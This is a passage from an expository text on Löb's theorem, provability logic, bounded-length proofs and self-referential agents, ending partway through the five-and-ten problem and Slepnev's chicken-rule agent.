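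The standard □ for PA meets all three conditions. So do the standard provability predicates of much weaker theories, down to IΣ₁, a fragment of PA that allows induction only for a limited class of formulas.

### The proof

Assume that T meets the conditions and proves □P → P for some particular P. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → P. In words, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then P". T then proves each of the following lines:

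| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → P) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | D1 applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P) | D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 8 | □ψ → □P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □P → P | the assumption |
| 10 | □ψ → P | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | line 10 and the other half of line 1 |
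| 12 | □ψ | D1 applied to line 11 |
| 13 | P | lines 10 and 12 |

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then P" appears to prove any P. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because the first eight lines show only that a proof of ψ would lead to a proof of P, and getting from a proof of P to P requires the assumption in line 9. The whole argument can also be formalized in T, so T proves □(□P → P) → □P.

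### Which reflection sentences a theory proves

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is ⊥, the contradiction 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), Löb's theorem implies that T proves ⊥.

Conversely, if T proves P, it also proves □P → P, because a conditional follows from its "then" part. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that T proves □P → P for exactly the sentences P that it proves. PA proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but if PA is consistent, it does not prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". PA also fails to prove the conditional for some true sentences. For example, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA does not prove a certain true strengthening of Ramsey's theorem in combinatorics, so PA does not prove that this statement is true if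 provable.

Löb's theorem also settles Henkin's question. H is equivalent to □H, so PA proves □H → H, and therefore H. We can turn H into a program that searches for a PA proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds such a proof. By Löb's theorem a proof exists, so the program finds it and returns 1.

Emmy can still rely on a proof she has in front of her. For any particular t and P, PA proves "if t is a proof of P, then P". If t is a proof of P, PA proves P, and if it isn't, PA proves that it isn't. The logician Sergei Artemov calls this explicit reflection, and in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) he traces the idea to a lecture Gödel gave in 1938. Löb's theorem restricts the step from "there is some proof of P" to P. Emmy needs that step when she relies on proofs she hasn't seen, such as those a successor will find. Löb's theorem also lets some agents prove misleading things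 about their own choices.

### Provability logic

The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, isolates the part of this reasoning that depends only on □. Its sentences are built from letters, the ordinary connectives and □. Its axioms are the tautologies, D2 and Löb's axiom □(□p → p) → □p. Its rules are modus ponens and the inference from a theorem A to □A. D3 follows from these axioms and rules.

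Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a modal sentence is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by reading □ as provability in PA and replacing the modal sentence's letters with arithmetical sentences. GL is decidable, although arithmetic isn't. Arbital's *Provability logic* explains that GL covers only sentences in which quantifiers have a restricted role, and that provability logic with full quantifiers is undecidable.

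Decidability is useful for analysing agents whose actions depend on what they can prove. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what programs do from their text. But if "the agent does a" is equivalent to some combination of statements about provability, we can often calculate what the agent does. An equation such as p ↔ ¬□p, in which p occurs on the right only inside □, has exactly one solution up to provable equivalence, and an algorithm can find it.

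When no other letters are involved, the calculation is easy to do by hand. We evaluate each sentence at stages 0, 1, 2, …, counting □A as true at a stage if A is true at all earlier stages. Every □A is true at stage 0 because there are no earlier stages. GL proves a sentence without letters exactly when it is true at every stage. The truth value of each such sentence eventually stops changing, and if PA is sound, the final value is the sentence's actual truth value.

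| Equation for p | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Later stages | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | any provable sentence |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |

Henkin's sentence satisfies p ↔ □p. Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, so it is equivalent to Con(PA). *Provability Logic*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, gives the same solution. The equation p ↔ □¬p describes a program that returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof that it won't return 1. According to the table, it returns 1 only if PA is inconsistent, so if PA is sound, the program searches forever. PA cannot prove that the program searches forever, because it would then also prove Con(PA).

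All of this assumes that the agent can search through proofs of any length. A bounded form of Löb's theorem applies to agents with limited time.

### Soundness, stronger theories and other proof predicates

If PA is sound, every instance of □P → P is true, but by Löb's theorem PA fails to prove most of them. The simplest stronger theory that proves them all is PA with the whole reflection principle for PA added as axioms, and it is sound if PA is. However, Löb's theorem also applies to this theory's own provability predicate.

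The theorem also depends on which predicate □ stands for. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a deliberately contrived example, "x is provable and x is not the sentence 0 = 1". If T is consistent, this predicate is true of exactly T's theorems, and T trivially proves that 0 = 1 isn't provable in this sense. The predicate violates D2, because if T could prove D2 for it, T would prove that P and P → ⊥ are never both provable, which is ordinary consistency.

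Rosser's predicate is less obviously contrived. A Rosser proof of P is a proof of P with no smaller-numbered proof of not-P. PA can prove its consistency in Rosser's sense because it has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and can check that no smaller-numbered proof proves 0 = 1. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), some versions of Rosser's predicate satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3. None can satisfy both, since PA would then be inconsistent. Solomon Feferman's 1960 predicate counts a sentence as an axiom only if the axioms up to that point in a fixed list are consistent. PA proves consistency in this sense almost by definition, but the predicate does not satisfy D3.

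These proofs provide little assurance. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that even Robinson arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories. It does so whenever the inconsistent theory has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 that comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

The conditions are sufficient for Gödel's second theorem, but not all of them are necessary. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2025) treats the theorem as a family of results, in which different formulas for "T is consistent" need different conditions. For ¬□⊥, D3 and two principles that are jointly weaker than D2 are enough. The first principle is that if two sentences are provably equivalent, either both are provable or neither is. The second is that if P and Q are each provable, so is "P and Q".

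Some weak theories do prove their own consistency. Dan Willard constructed theories of arithmetic that do so for certain systems of deduction. These theories cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which blocks the usual argument that a theory can't prove its own consistency. But weakness alone doesn't guarantee such a proof. Grobner notes that D3 may fail for Robinson arithmetic, yet *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) records that Robinson arithmetic doesn't prove its own consistency.

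### Artemov's consistency scheme

Artemov keeps PA and the standard proof predicate but argues, first in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), that PA can prove its own consistency. He replaces Con(PA), a single sentence about all numbers, with a scheme that has a separate sentence for each number: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not such a code, and so on.

If PA is consistent, it can prove each of these sentences by direct checking, so their provability one by one is no achievement. Artemov asks for a computable procedure that turns each number n into a PA proof that n is not a proof of 0 = 1, along with a proof in PA that the procedure always works. He calls the pair a selector proof. His procedure works on a derivation n as follows:

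1. Find how complex the formulas in the derivation are.
2. Take a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA has one for each level, although Tarski's theorem rules out a single definition for all levels.
3. Show that the axioms used in the derivation are true in this sense and that the rules preserve truth.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, conclude that the derivation doesn't end with it.

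PA therefore proves "for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1". Deriving Con(PA) from this would require using the reflection principle to drop the words "PA proves that".

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes its usual interpretation. David Hilbert, whose programme called for consistency proofs, was concerned with actual finite derivations. PA also has non-standard models, which contain elements larger than every ordinary number, and Con(PA) has to hold of them too. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent, and that the scheme is the faithful way to express PA's consistency.

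The claim met objections on a foundations of mathematics mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, replied that logicians had long known similar results about weaker, schematic statements, and that he saw no new philosophical insight. Heck's objection is more damaging. For every theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, IΣ₁ proves that, for each n, T proves that n is not a T-proof of 0 = 1. If T is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including these. If T is consistent, no n is such a proof, and T can verify this for each n by calculation. The result holds even for PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom, so it cannot distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one.

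Artemov answered that this was a technical notion he had rejected. In his 2026 paper, he acknowledges that a trick selector works even when the theory is inconsistent, and compares it to Rosser's predicate. In his view, one first needs a genuine informal proof of consistency, and the formal version only shows that the proof uses nothing beyond PA. He adds that choosing Con(PA) over Rosser's formula also takes informal judgement. Heck objected that Artemov's informal proof just proves the informal counterpart of the weak statement.

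Grobner takes a position in between. He requires the selector to find the finitely many axioms that a derivation uses and to rely on a proof that those axioms are consistent, which excludes the trick. He shows that ZF set theory has such selectors too. However, Artemov reports that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA) or any stronger theory, which Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) describes as "a firm upper limit".

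The two sides accept the same theorems but disagree about which of them should be called "PA proves its own consistency". Someone who doubts PA gains little from the formal part of Artemov's proof, because an inconsistent theory can have a similar one. Emmy gains a way to show that any derivation she is given doesn't end in a contradiction. But as Grobner says, selector proofs don't provide the reflection principle, so they don't give her the assurance she wanted.

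### From proof to belief

The proof of Löb's theorem never uses the fact that □ means provability. It works for any operator that satisfies the three conditions and has a sentence like ψ. Raymond Smullyan used this in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986), where the theorems of a theory become the beliefs of a reasoner. Write BP for "she believes P". Löb's theorem applies to her if:

- she believes every tautology and whatever follows by modus ponens from her beliefs, and believes that her beliefs are closed in this way;
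- whenever she believes P, she believes that she believes P, and she believes this about herself;
- for every P, there is a sentence ψ that she believes to be equivalent to Bψ → P.

If such a reasoner believes BP → P (if she believes P, then P is true), she believes P. Smullyan called reasoners with this property modest, because they don't trust that a belief in P would be true unless they already believe P.

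Suppose a patient is convinced that a cure will work if she believes it will. Her doctor hands her a card that reads "If you believe what this card says, the cure will work." If she meets Smullyan's conditions, she can follow the thirteen lines of the proof, with the card's sentence as ψ, and come to believe that the cure will work. The cure will then work if her original conviction was true.

A consistent reasoner of this kind cannot believe that she is consistent. She also cannot safely believe that whenever she believes that she believes something, she does believe it. If she did, she would believe BB⊥ → B⊥. By Löb's theorem with B⊥ as P, she would then believe B⊥, that is, believe that she believes a contradiction. Either this belief is false or she is inconsistent.

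All of this is a theorem for an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA. Applying it to a person depends on strong assumptions, such as that the person believes every consequence of their beliefs, which nobody does.

Standard logics of belief make most of these assumptions anyway. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has the axiom ¬B⊥, which is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes every theorem, so B(B⊥ → ⊥) holds. Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, which contradicts the axiom. The logics of knowledge S4 and S5 become inconsistent in a similar way, because they assume that whatever is known is true.

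Ahrenbach proposes dropping the assumption that someone who believes P also believes that she believes it, and likewise for knowledge. In his replacement logics, beliefs are consistent, knowledge is true, and an agent believes P only if her knowing P is consistent with her beliefs. A weaker version requires only that it be consistent with what she knows. Löb's theorem no longer follows in these logics.

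But the replacements still assume that whatever she knows is true and that she knows every theorem, and these two assumptions are enough for a contradiction. Write KP for "she knows P", and let φ be a sentence equivalent to ¬Kφ, "she does not know this sentence". If Kφ, then φ is true, so ¬Kφ. This proves ¬Kφ, which is equivalent to φ, so φ is a theorem. She knows every theorem, so Kφ, which contradicts ¬Kφ. Ahrenbach himself insists that human-like agents can express such sentences. Richard Montague published a similar result in 1963, and Perlis argued in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (1986) that modal logics of knowledge and belief are no safer than other formalisms once they contain self-reference.

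The argument about φ does not apply to belief, since beliefs can be false. So one can weaken Ahrenbach's logic further by dropping knowledge and letting the agent believe P without believing that she believes it. Emmy cannot be such an agent if her beliefs are the theorems of PA, because D3 is then a fact about arithmetic.

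## When time and memory are limited

The theorems of Gödel, Turing and Löb allow computations of any duration and proofs of any length, but real agents have limited time and memory. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the theorems therefore cannot affect AI systems. He reasons that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, and that exhaustive checking would in principle answer every question about a finite world.

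### Exhaustive checking

If a domain is finite and we know its functions and relations completely, we can settle every statement about it by checking cases, so its theory is consistent, complete and decidable. For example, take the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with an addition that wraps round so that 1 + 2 = 0, and the statement "for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0". Here "for every x" means "for 0 and for 1 and for 2", and "there is a y" means "0 or 1 or 2 will do". The statement therefore reduces to a combination of nine equations, which we can look up in the addition table. It is true because 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 all equal 0.

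Hibbard uses a calculation by Lloyd to estimate that the universe can have at most 2^(10¹²⁴) states over the next trillion years. He concludes that agents can reason about their actions without PA or any other theory of infinite sets, and so avoid the difficulties that come from Gödel's theorems.

But no agent in this universe could do the checking. A single "for every state" expands into as many as 2^(10¹²⁴) statements. On Hibbard's figures, the trillion years contain about 5 × 10⁶¹ time steps and the universe holds at most 10¹²⁴ bits. If every bit could check one statement at every step, the total would be fewer than 10¹⁸⁶ checks. Exhaustive checking is practical only for small domains, such as the 19,683 ways of filling a noughts-and-crosses board with noughts, crosses and blanks.

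Hibbard concedes that a finite agent may lack the resources for his procedure. The agent may then have to search for proofs, starting from equations and procedures that describe the world more compactly, and it will fail to prove some true statements. Hibbard considers this a different problem from Gödel's, and he is right that such statements are intractable for the agent, not undecidable.

However, an agent that needs short proofs has a good reason to use a theory like PA. Suppose Emmy wants to know whether a sorting program works on every list of up to a million entries. She cannot check all the lists, but a proof by induction on the length of the list might take only a page. Gödel's and Löb's theorems hold for PA no matter what computer is searching for its proofs. With limited time and memory, Emmy may also be unable to find proofs that do exist.

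### Predicting a decider with a deadline

The halting problem becomes decidable with a time limit, since we can run the program until the limit. But a short question can require a very long run. For example, we can ask in one line whether a program halts within 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second could need about 30 trillion years to find out by running it.

Lloyd's argument that no program can predict every decider relied on deciders that may never decide. Lloyd has a second argument for deciders with a deadline. Decider d has T(|d| + |k|) steps to answer problem k, where |d| and |k| are the lengths of the two numbers in bits and T is an increasing function. Let f(d, k) be 1 if d answers yes by the deadline, and 0 if it answers no or misses the deadline. We can compute f by running d until the deadline. Now suppose that some program always computes f(d, k) within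 the same deadline:

1. We use the program to write a decider g that, on problem k, computes f(k, k) and gives the opposite answer.
2. Let e be the number of g. On problem e, g has T(2|e|) steps, which is also how long the supposed program may take to compute f(e, e).
3. So g answers in time, and f(e, e) must equal its answer. But g gives the opposite of f(e, e), which is a contradiction.

Any program that computes f must therefore sometimes take longer than the deadline. This is a form of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Lloyd's sketch leaves out the few steps that g needs to copy k and reverse the answer. Exact versions of the theorem allow for these steps by leaving a gap between the two time limits.

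A slower program for f leads to no contradiction. If g uses one, it misses the deadline on problem e, so f(e, e) is 0, and g eventually answers yes, but too late for the answer to count. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that g needs at most a constant multiple of T² steps. So if the deciders have a million steps, this general method of prediction may need about a trillion.

The theorem shows that every general method of predicting decisions is too slow in some cases, but not that these cases are common or that any particular person's decisions are among them. It therefore does not support Lloyd's conclusion that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, put in at least as much computational effort as we do. For example, a decider that counts to a billion and then answers yes is easy to predict from its code. Lloyd himself gives a thermostat with two internal states, "too cold"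 and "OK", as an example of a very simple decider, and accepts that its behaviour is fully predictable.

The theorem also concerns the number of steps in a computation, not how long they take. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and reaches the decision before the brain does. The computer may take many more steps than the brain, as long as it takes them quickly enough.

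### Proofs that there is no short contradiction

Incompleteness also changes when we limit the length of proofs. For a theory T, let Con_T(n) be the sentence "no T-proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, it can prove Con_T(n) for any particular n with a proof that checks every string of up to n symbols. Gödel's second theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the single claim that covers every n. But the number of strings to check grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100.

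*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) recounts the search for shorter proofs of Con_T(n). In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that any proof of Con_T(n) in T needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Pudlák later proved that it is, for a wide class of theories. The short proofs exist because a proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, and T can define truth for formulas of limited complexity, as in Artemov's procedure.

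The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. It uses a program that searches all strings of up to n symbols for a T-proof that the program will return 0. The program returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. If T is sound, the search fails, because finding a proof would make the program return 1 and the proof's conclusion would be false. The program therefore returns 0. T can prove this by going through every step of the failed search, but any T-proof that the program returns 0 has more than n symbols.

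Let δₙ be the sentence "the program returns 0". We can now derive a bound for Con_T(n):

1. If δₙ had a T-proof with at most n symbols, T could verify that proof and conclude that the program returns 1. This would give a contradiction in T with at most n^c symbols, for some constant c and all large n.
2. T can follow this reasoning, so it has a very short proof that Con_T(n^c) implies δₙ.
3. Every proof of δₙ has more than n symbols, so every proof of Con_T(n^c) must have nearly n symbols.
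4. Writing m for n^c, we find that a proof of Con_T(m) needs roughly m^(1/c) symbols.

Later work raised the lower bound to about n/(log n)² for proof systems that can introduce a name for an object with a known property. So although Gödel's theorem prevents T from proving its own consistency outright, T can prove its consistency up to a given length with a moderately long proof.

Even a moderate increase in proof length can matter to a program with a fixed limit on its searches. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use a program like the one above to show that a proof that a search has failed may have to be longer than the search's own length limit. They consider it an open question whether their theory, a slight extension of PA, can prove its own consistency up to length n in only about n symbols. Some of their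 results about programs that reason about each other depend on the answer.

### The consistency of stronger theories

The proofs may have to be much longer when T proves the bounded consistency of a stronger theory. In 1986 Pudlák asked whether T has proofs, of length polynomial in n, that no proof of up to n symbols derives a contradiction from T + Con(T). He conjectures that it does not, and he expects the same whenever a theory has to prove the bounded consistency of a sufficiently stronger one.

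Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, explain why nobody has proved the conjecture about T + Con(T). A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Pudlák acknowledges that no formal evidence supports his conjectures. He bases them on the expectation that basic theorems of proof theory have counterparts for proofs of limited length.

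A stronger theory does not always make the proofs long. Freund and Pakhomov's example uses a function F that grows so fast that PA cannot prove F(x) has a value for every x. It also uses the fragments of PA called IΣ₁, IΣ₂ and so on, which allow induction for increasingly complex formulas. The "slow consistency" of PA is the statement that IΣₓ is consistent whenever F(x) has a value.

PA cannot prove this statement, so adding it as an axiom gives a stronger theory, but that theory still cannot prove Con(PA). Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs that the stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Their method does not work if the added axiom is the ordinary Con(PA), so the result does not refute Pudlák's conjecture. It does show that PA can have short proofs of a theory's bounded consistency even when it cannot prove that the theory is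 consistent.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

□ₙP means that P has a T-proof with at most n symbols. For any particular n and P, T proves □ₙP → P by checking each of the finitely many strings with at most n symbols, as in explicit reflection. So Löb's theorem does not stop Emmy from trusting proofs of P up to a fixed length, although the checking may take more time or memory than she has. She faces the difficulty again when she wants a single argument that covers every length.

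Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Each derivability condition now comes with a length:

| Condition | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T proves P, it proves □P | If T proves P in k symbols, it proves □ₖP in E(k) symbols |
| D2 | □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | □ₐ(P → Q) → (□_b P → □_(a+b+c) Q), for a constant c |
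| D3 | □P → □□P | □ₖP → □_(E(k)) □ₖP |

The function E bounds the length of the proof needed to show that a k-symbol proof exists. Critch also assumes that T can represent every computable function, that the number k takes about log k symbols to write in T, and that proofs in T can use abbreviations.

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(C log k) for every constant C. Suppose T proves, in a single proof, that □_(f(k)) p(k) → p(k) holds for all k. Then p(k) holds for every k above some threshold, and T proves this.

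The proof follows that of Löb's original theorem but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that T proves equivalent to □_(g(k)) ψ(k) → p(k).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols. With about log k more symbols, we get a proof of □_(g(k)) ψ(k) → p(k). A further proof with E(g(k)) symbols establishes □_(g(k)) ψ(k). Together they prove p(k), and for large k the total is below f(k).
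2. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So T proves □_(g(k)) ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k, which is equivalent to ψ(k).
3. This is one proof of fixed length for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, which eventually leaves the total below g(k). So T proves □_(g(k)) ψ(k) for all large k.
4. Combining the last two steps gives p(k).

One example is a program that searches for a proof, with at most k symbols, that it will return 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. When k is too small for any proof to fit, it returns 0. But T can prove, for all k at once, that the program returns 1 if such a proof exists. By Critch's theorem with f(k) = k, T proves that the program returns 1 for every large enough k. The proof for a particular k needs only about log k symbols beyond a fixed amount, so the program finds one. Critch uses similar reasoning to show that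 two programs can cooperate by searching for proofs about each other.

How large k has to be depends partly on E. Critch expected E to grow roughly linearly in practical theorem provers. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a polynomial of degree 16 bounds E in their own theory, and checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. This bound is enough for the theorem with f(k) = k, because k eventually outgrows any fixed power of log k. They also state the conclusion slightly differently, saying that beyond some threshold, each p(k) has a proof with at most k symbols. This follows from Critch's version, since applying his general proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols.

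The threshold above which the theorem applies can be very large. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, k overtakes (log k)¹⁶ for good only at about 3.5 × 10³², which is far more symbols than any computer could store. Verifying proofs may require much less than the bound allows, so the theorem may apply to much smaller searches. But showing that it applies to a particular machine requires an estimate of the threshold, and the theorem proves only that the threshold exists.

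### One's source code, one's run and one's world

Emmy can have her complete source code even if her memory is limited, because the code can be much smaller than the memory she uses when running it. As Critch points out, we can already give a theorem prover its own source code and ask it for proofs about that code.

If each simulated step takes at least one real step, no run that ends can include a complete step-by-step simulation of itself. Suppose Emmy's run takes N steps. Simulating all of it would take at least N steps, which leaves none for starting the simulation or using its result. Lloyd remarked that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself, and this limit is the part of his remark that holds for every decider. Emmy may still be able to simulate part of her run or work out the result in some other way. For example, if the last line of her code returns 5 whatever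 happened before, she can read that line and skip the rest.

Memory imposes a similar limit. If Emmy has m bits of memory, she cannot reserve a part of it that always holds an exact copy of the whole, because that part has fewer than m bits. She also cannot represent each possible state of a larger world with a different memory configuration. A memory of 10 bits has 1,024 configurations and a world of 12 bits has 4,096 states, so on average four states must share each configuration. These limits come from counting and do not depend on Gödel's or Turing's theorems.

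The counting argument still allows Emmy to have a short, exact description of a very regular world. For example, a few lines of code determine the first trillion digits of π, which take far more space to store. But if she tried to compute her whole world's future step by step from such a description, the simulation would have to include her own run, and she would again run out of time. To learn her decision before she finishes making it, she needs a proof about her code that takes less time to find than the rest of her run.

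## Knowing one's own action: the five-and-ten problem

Proofs about her own code can also lead Emmy to choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. She looks for proofs of what she would get by taking each bill, and these proofs may use her source code. She can end up proving that taking the $10 bill would get her nothing, and so take the $5 bill. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem, and Demski and Garrabrant show it with two short programs.

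### How the agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

The universe program U runs the agent program A and returns A's output, which is either 5 or 10. That number is the agent's payoff in dollars.

A searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5. If it finds none in the time allowed, it returns 10.

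In PA, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If A returns 5, then "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true, and so is the same sentence with any other number in place of 0. So the fact that $5 is not better than $10 does not guarantee that the search will fail.

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose A finds a proof of P.
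2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, which makes the second half true as well.
5. So if A finds a proof of P, P is true.
6. This reasoning uses only the source code of A and U, so PA can carry it out and proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. A finds the proof and returns 5.

Since A has limited time, □ must mean "provable within A's limit", and the last two steps need the bounded form of Löb's theorem. They hold whenever the limit is large enough. With a very small limit, A finds no proof and returns 10, so in this case a longer search makes the agent do worse.

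Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but P is true only because A does not take the $10. PA also proves the informative sentence, in which x is 5 and y is 10, but this does not affect A's choice because its code responds only when x is greater than y.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the mistake to a simpler case. An agent chooses between coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100. Its rule is to choose death if it can prove that it will, and coffee otherwise. By Löb's theorem it chooses death, just as Henkin's program returns 1. A's code unintentionally contains a similar rule, because a proof that A returns 5 can be extended in a few lines to a proof of P, and a proof of P makes A return 5.

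### Which agents the theorem covers

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because A takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would prove one value for each bill and take the bill with the higher value. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) shows that such an agent can still fail if it knows the order in which it tries the possible values.

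Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, then every conditional about taking the $10 would be provable, and the agent would record the first value it tried, which is 0. It would record 5 for the $5 bill, and so take the $5. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove that it won't. If the agent tries 10 first for the $10 bill, the argument fails and the agent takes the $10.

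Benson-Tilsen proves that such an agent's action depends only on the true values of its options and the first value it tries for each. The argument works only if the agent knows its search order. Otherwise, PA could prove by the same reasoning that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

These theorems apply to agents that compare provable conditionals about their own output, not to a program that compares the numbers 5 and 10. Applying them to another decision-maker requires showing that it evaluates its options in a sufficiently similar way, and there is little sign that people do. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this absurd prediction does no harm, because she still takes the $10. The problem interests them because it is unclear how to work out the consequences of an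 action even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum. They do not offer it as a forecast of how machines will fail.

### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities runs into a related difficulty. The usual way to evaluate the $10 bill is to calculate the probability of each payoff given that the agent takes it:

P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

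Standard probability theory assigns 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood. If the agent knows its source code and returns 5, then "A returns 10" is a logical falsehood, and any probability conditional on it is 0/0, which is undefined. Provable implication fails differently, since it lets every possible outcome follow from an action that the agent provably won't take.

According to the weak version of the thesis that deliberation excludes prediction, a deliberating agent should not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of her options. An agent that believes every logical truth about its own code cannot follow this advice.

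### Short proofs, noise and exploration

Searching for proofs about its options from shortest to longest does not always protect the agent from spurious proofs, because these can be short too. The method works for the program U above, where the payoffs of both bills follow in a few lines from U's code. It fails in an example from Demski and Garrabrant, who replace U with a complicated program that provably gives the same results. A non-spurious proof then has to work through the complications, while a spurious one can bypass them, so the shortest proof is now spurious.

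The order of the search also depends on details of the proof system, and someone could choose these details to make the honest proofs long. The 2012 post on self-fulfilling proofs describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside and checks them before acting. A malicious proof searcher gives it a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid.

Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain what it will do, because its hardware can fail. The conditional probabilities are then well defined, but they can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, its circuits are probably damaged, and many other bad things will follow. So it expects going right to be terrible, even if the right path is excellent. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An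 agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about the case where it is in one.

Random errors cause further trouble if the world contains copies of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent, which normally takes both boxes but on rare occasions takes only the second by mistake. If the agent and the copy make errors independently, the second box is nearly always empty when the agent takes it alone, so taking one box looks worthless. The agent would learn that taking one box can earn $1,000,000 only if it and the copy made the error together. Slepnev, a programmer who worked on these problems, considered such linked errors unrealistic when the copies are separate players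 in a game.

An agent can also deliberately take each action with some small probability, a strategy that Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

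Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. If the applicant steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing it. She would then conclude from her experiments that stealing benefits her. But if she adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see this in her code and not hire her.

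### Acting against one's own proofs

A more drastic repair is for the agent to take any action that it proves it won't take. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing chicken with the universe, and developed the model with Vladimir Nesov. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Slepnev's agent works as follows:

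1. For each action a, it asks whether PA proves that it won't take a. If so, it takes a immediately.
2. Otherwise it finds, for each action, a payoff that PA proves to follow from the action.
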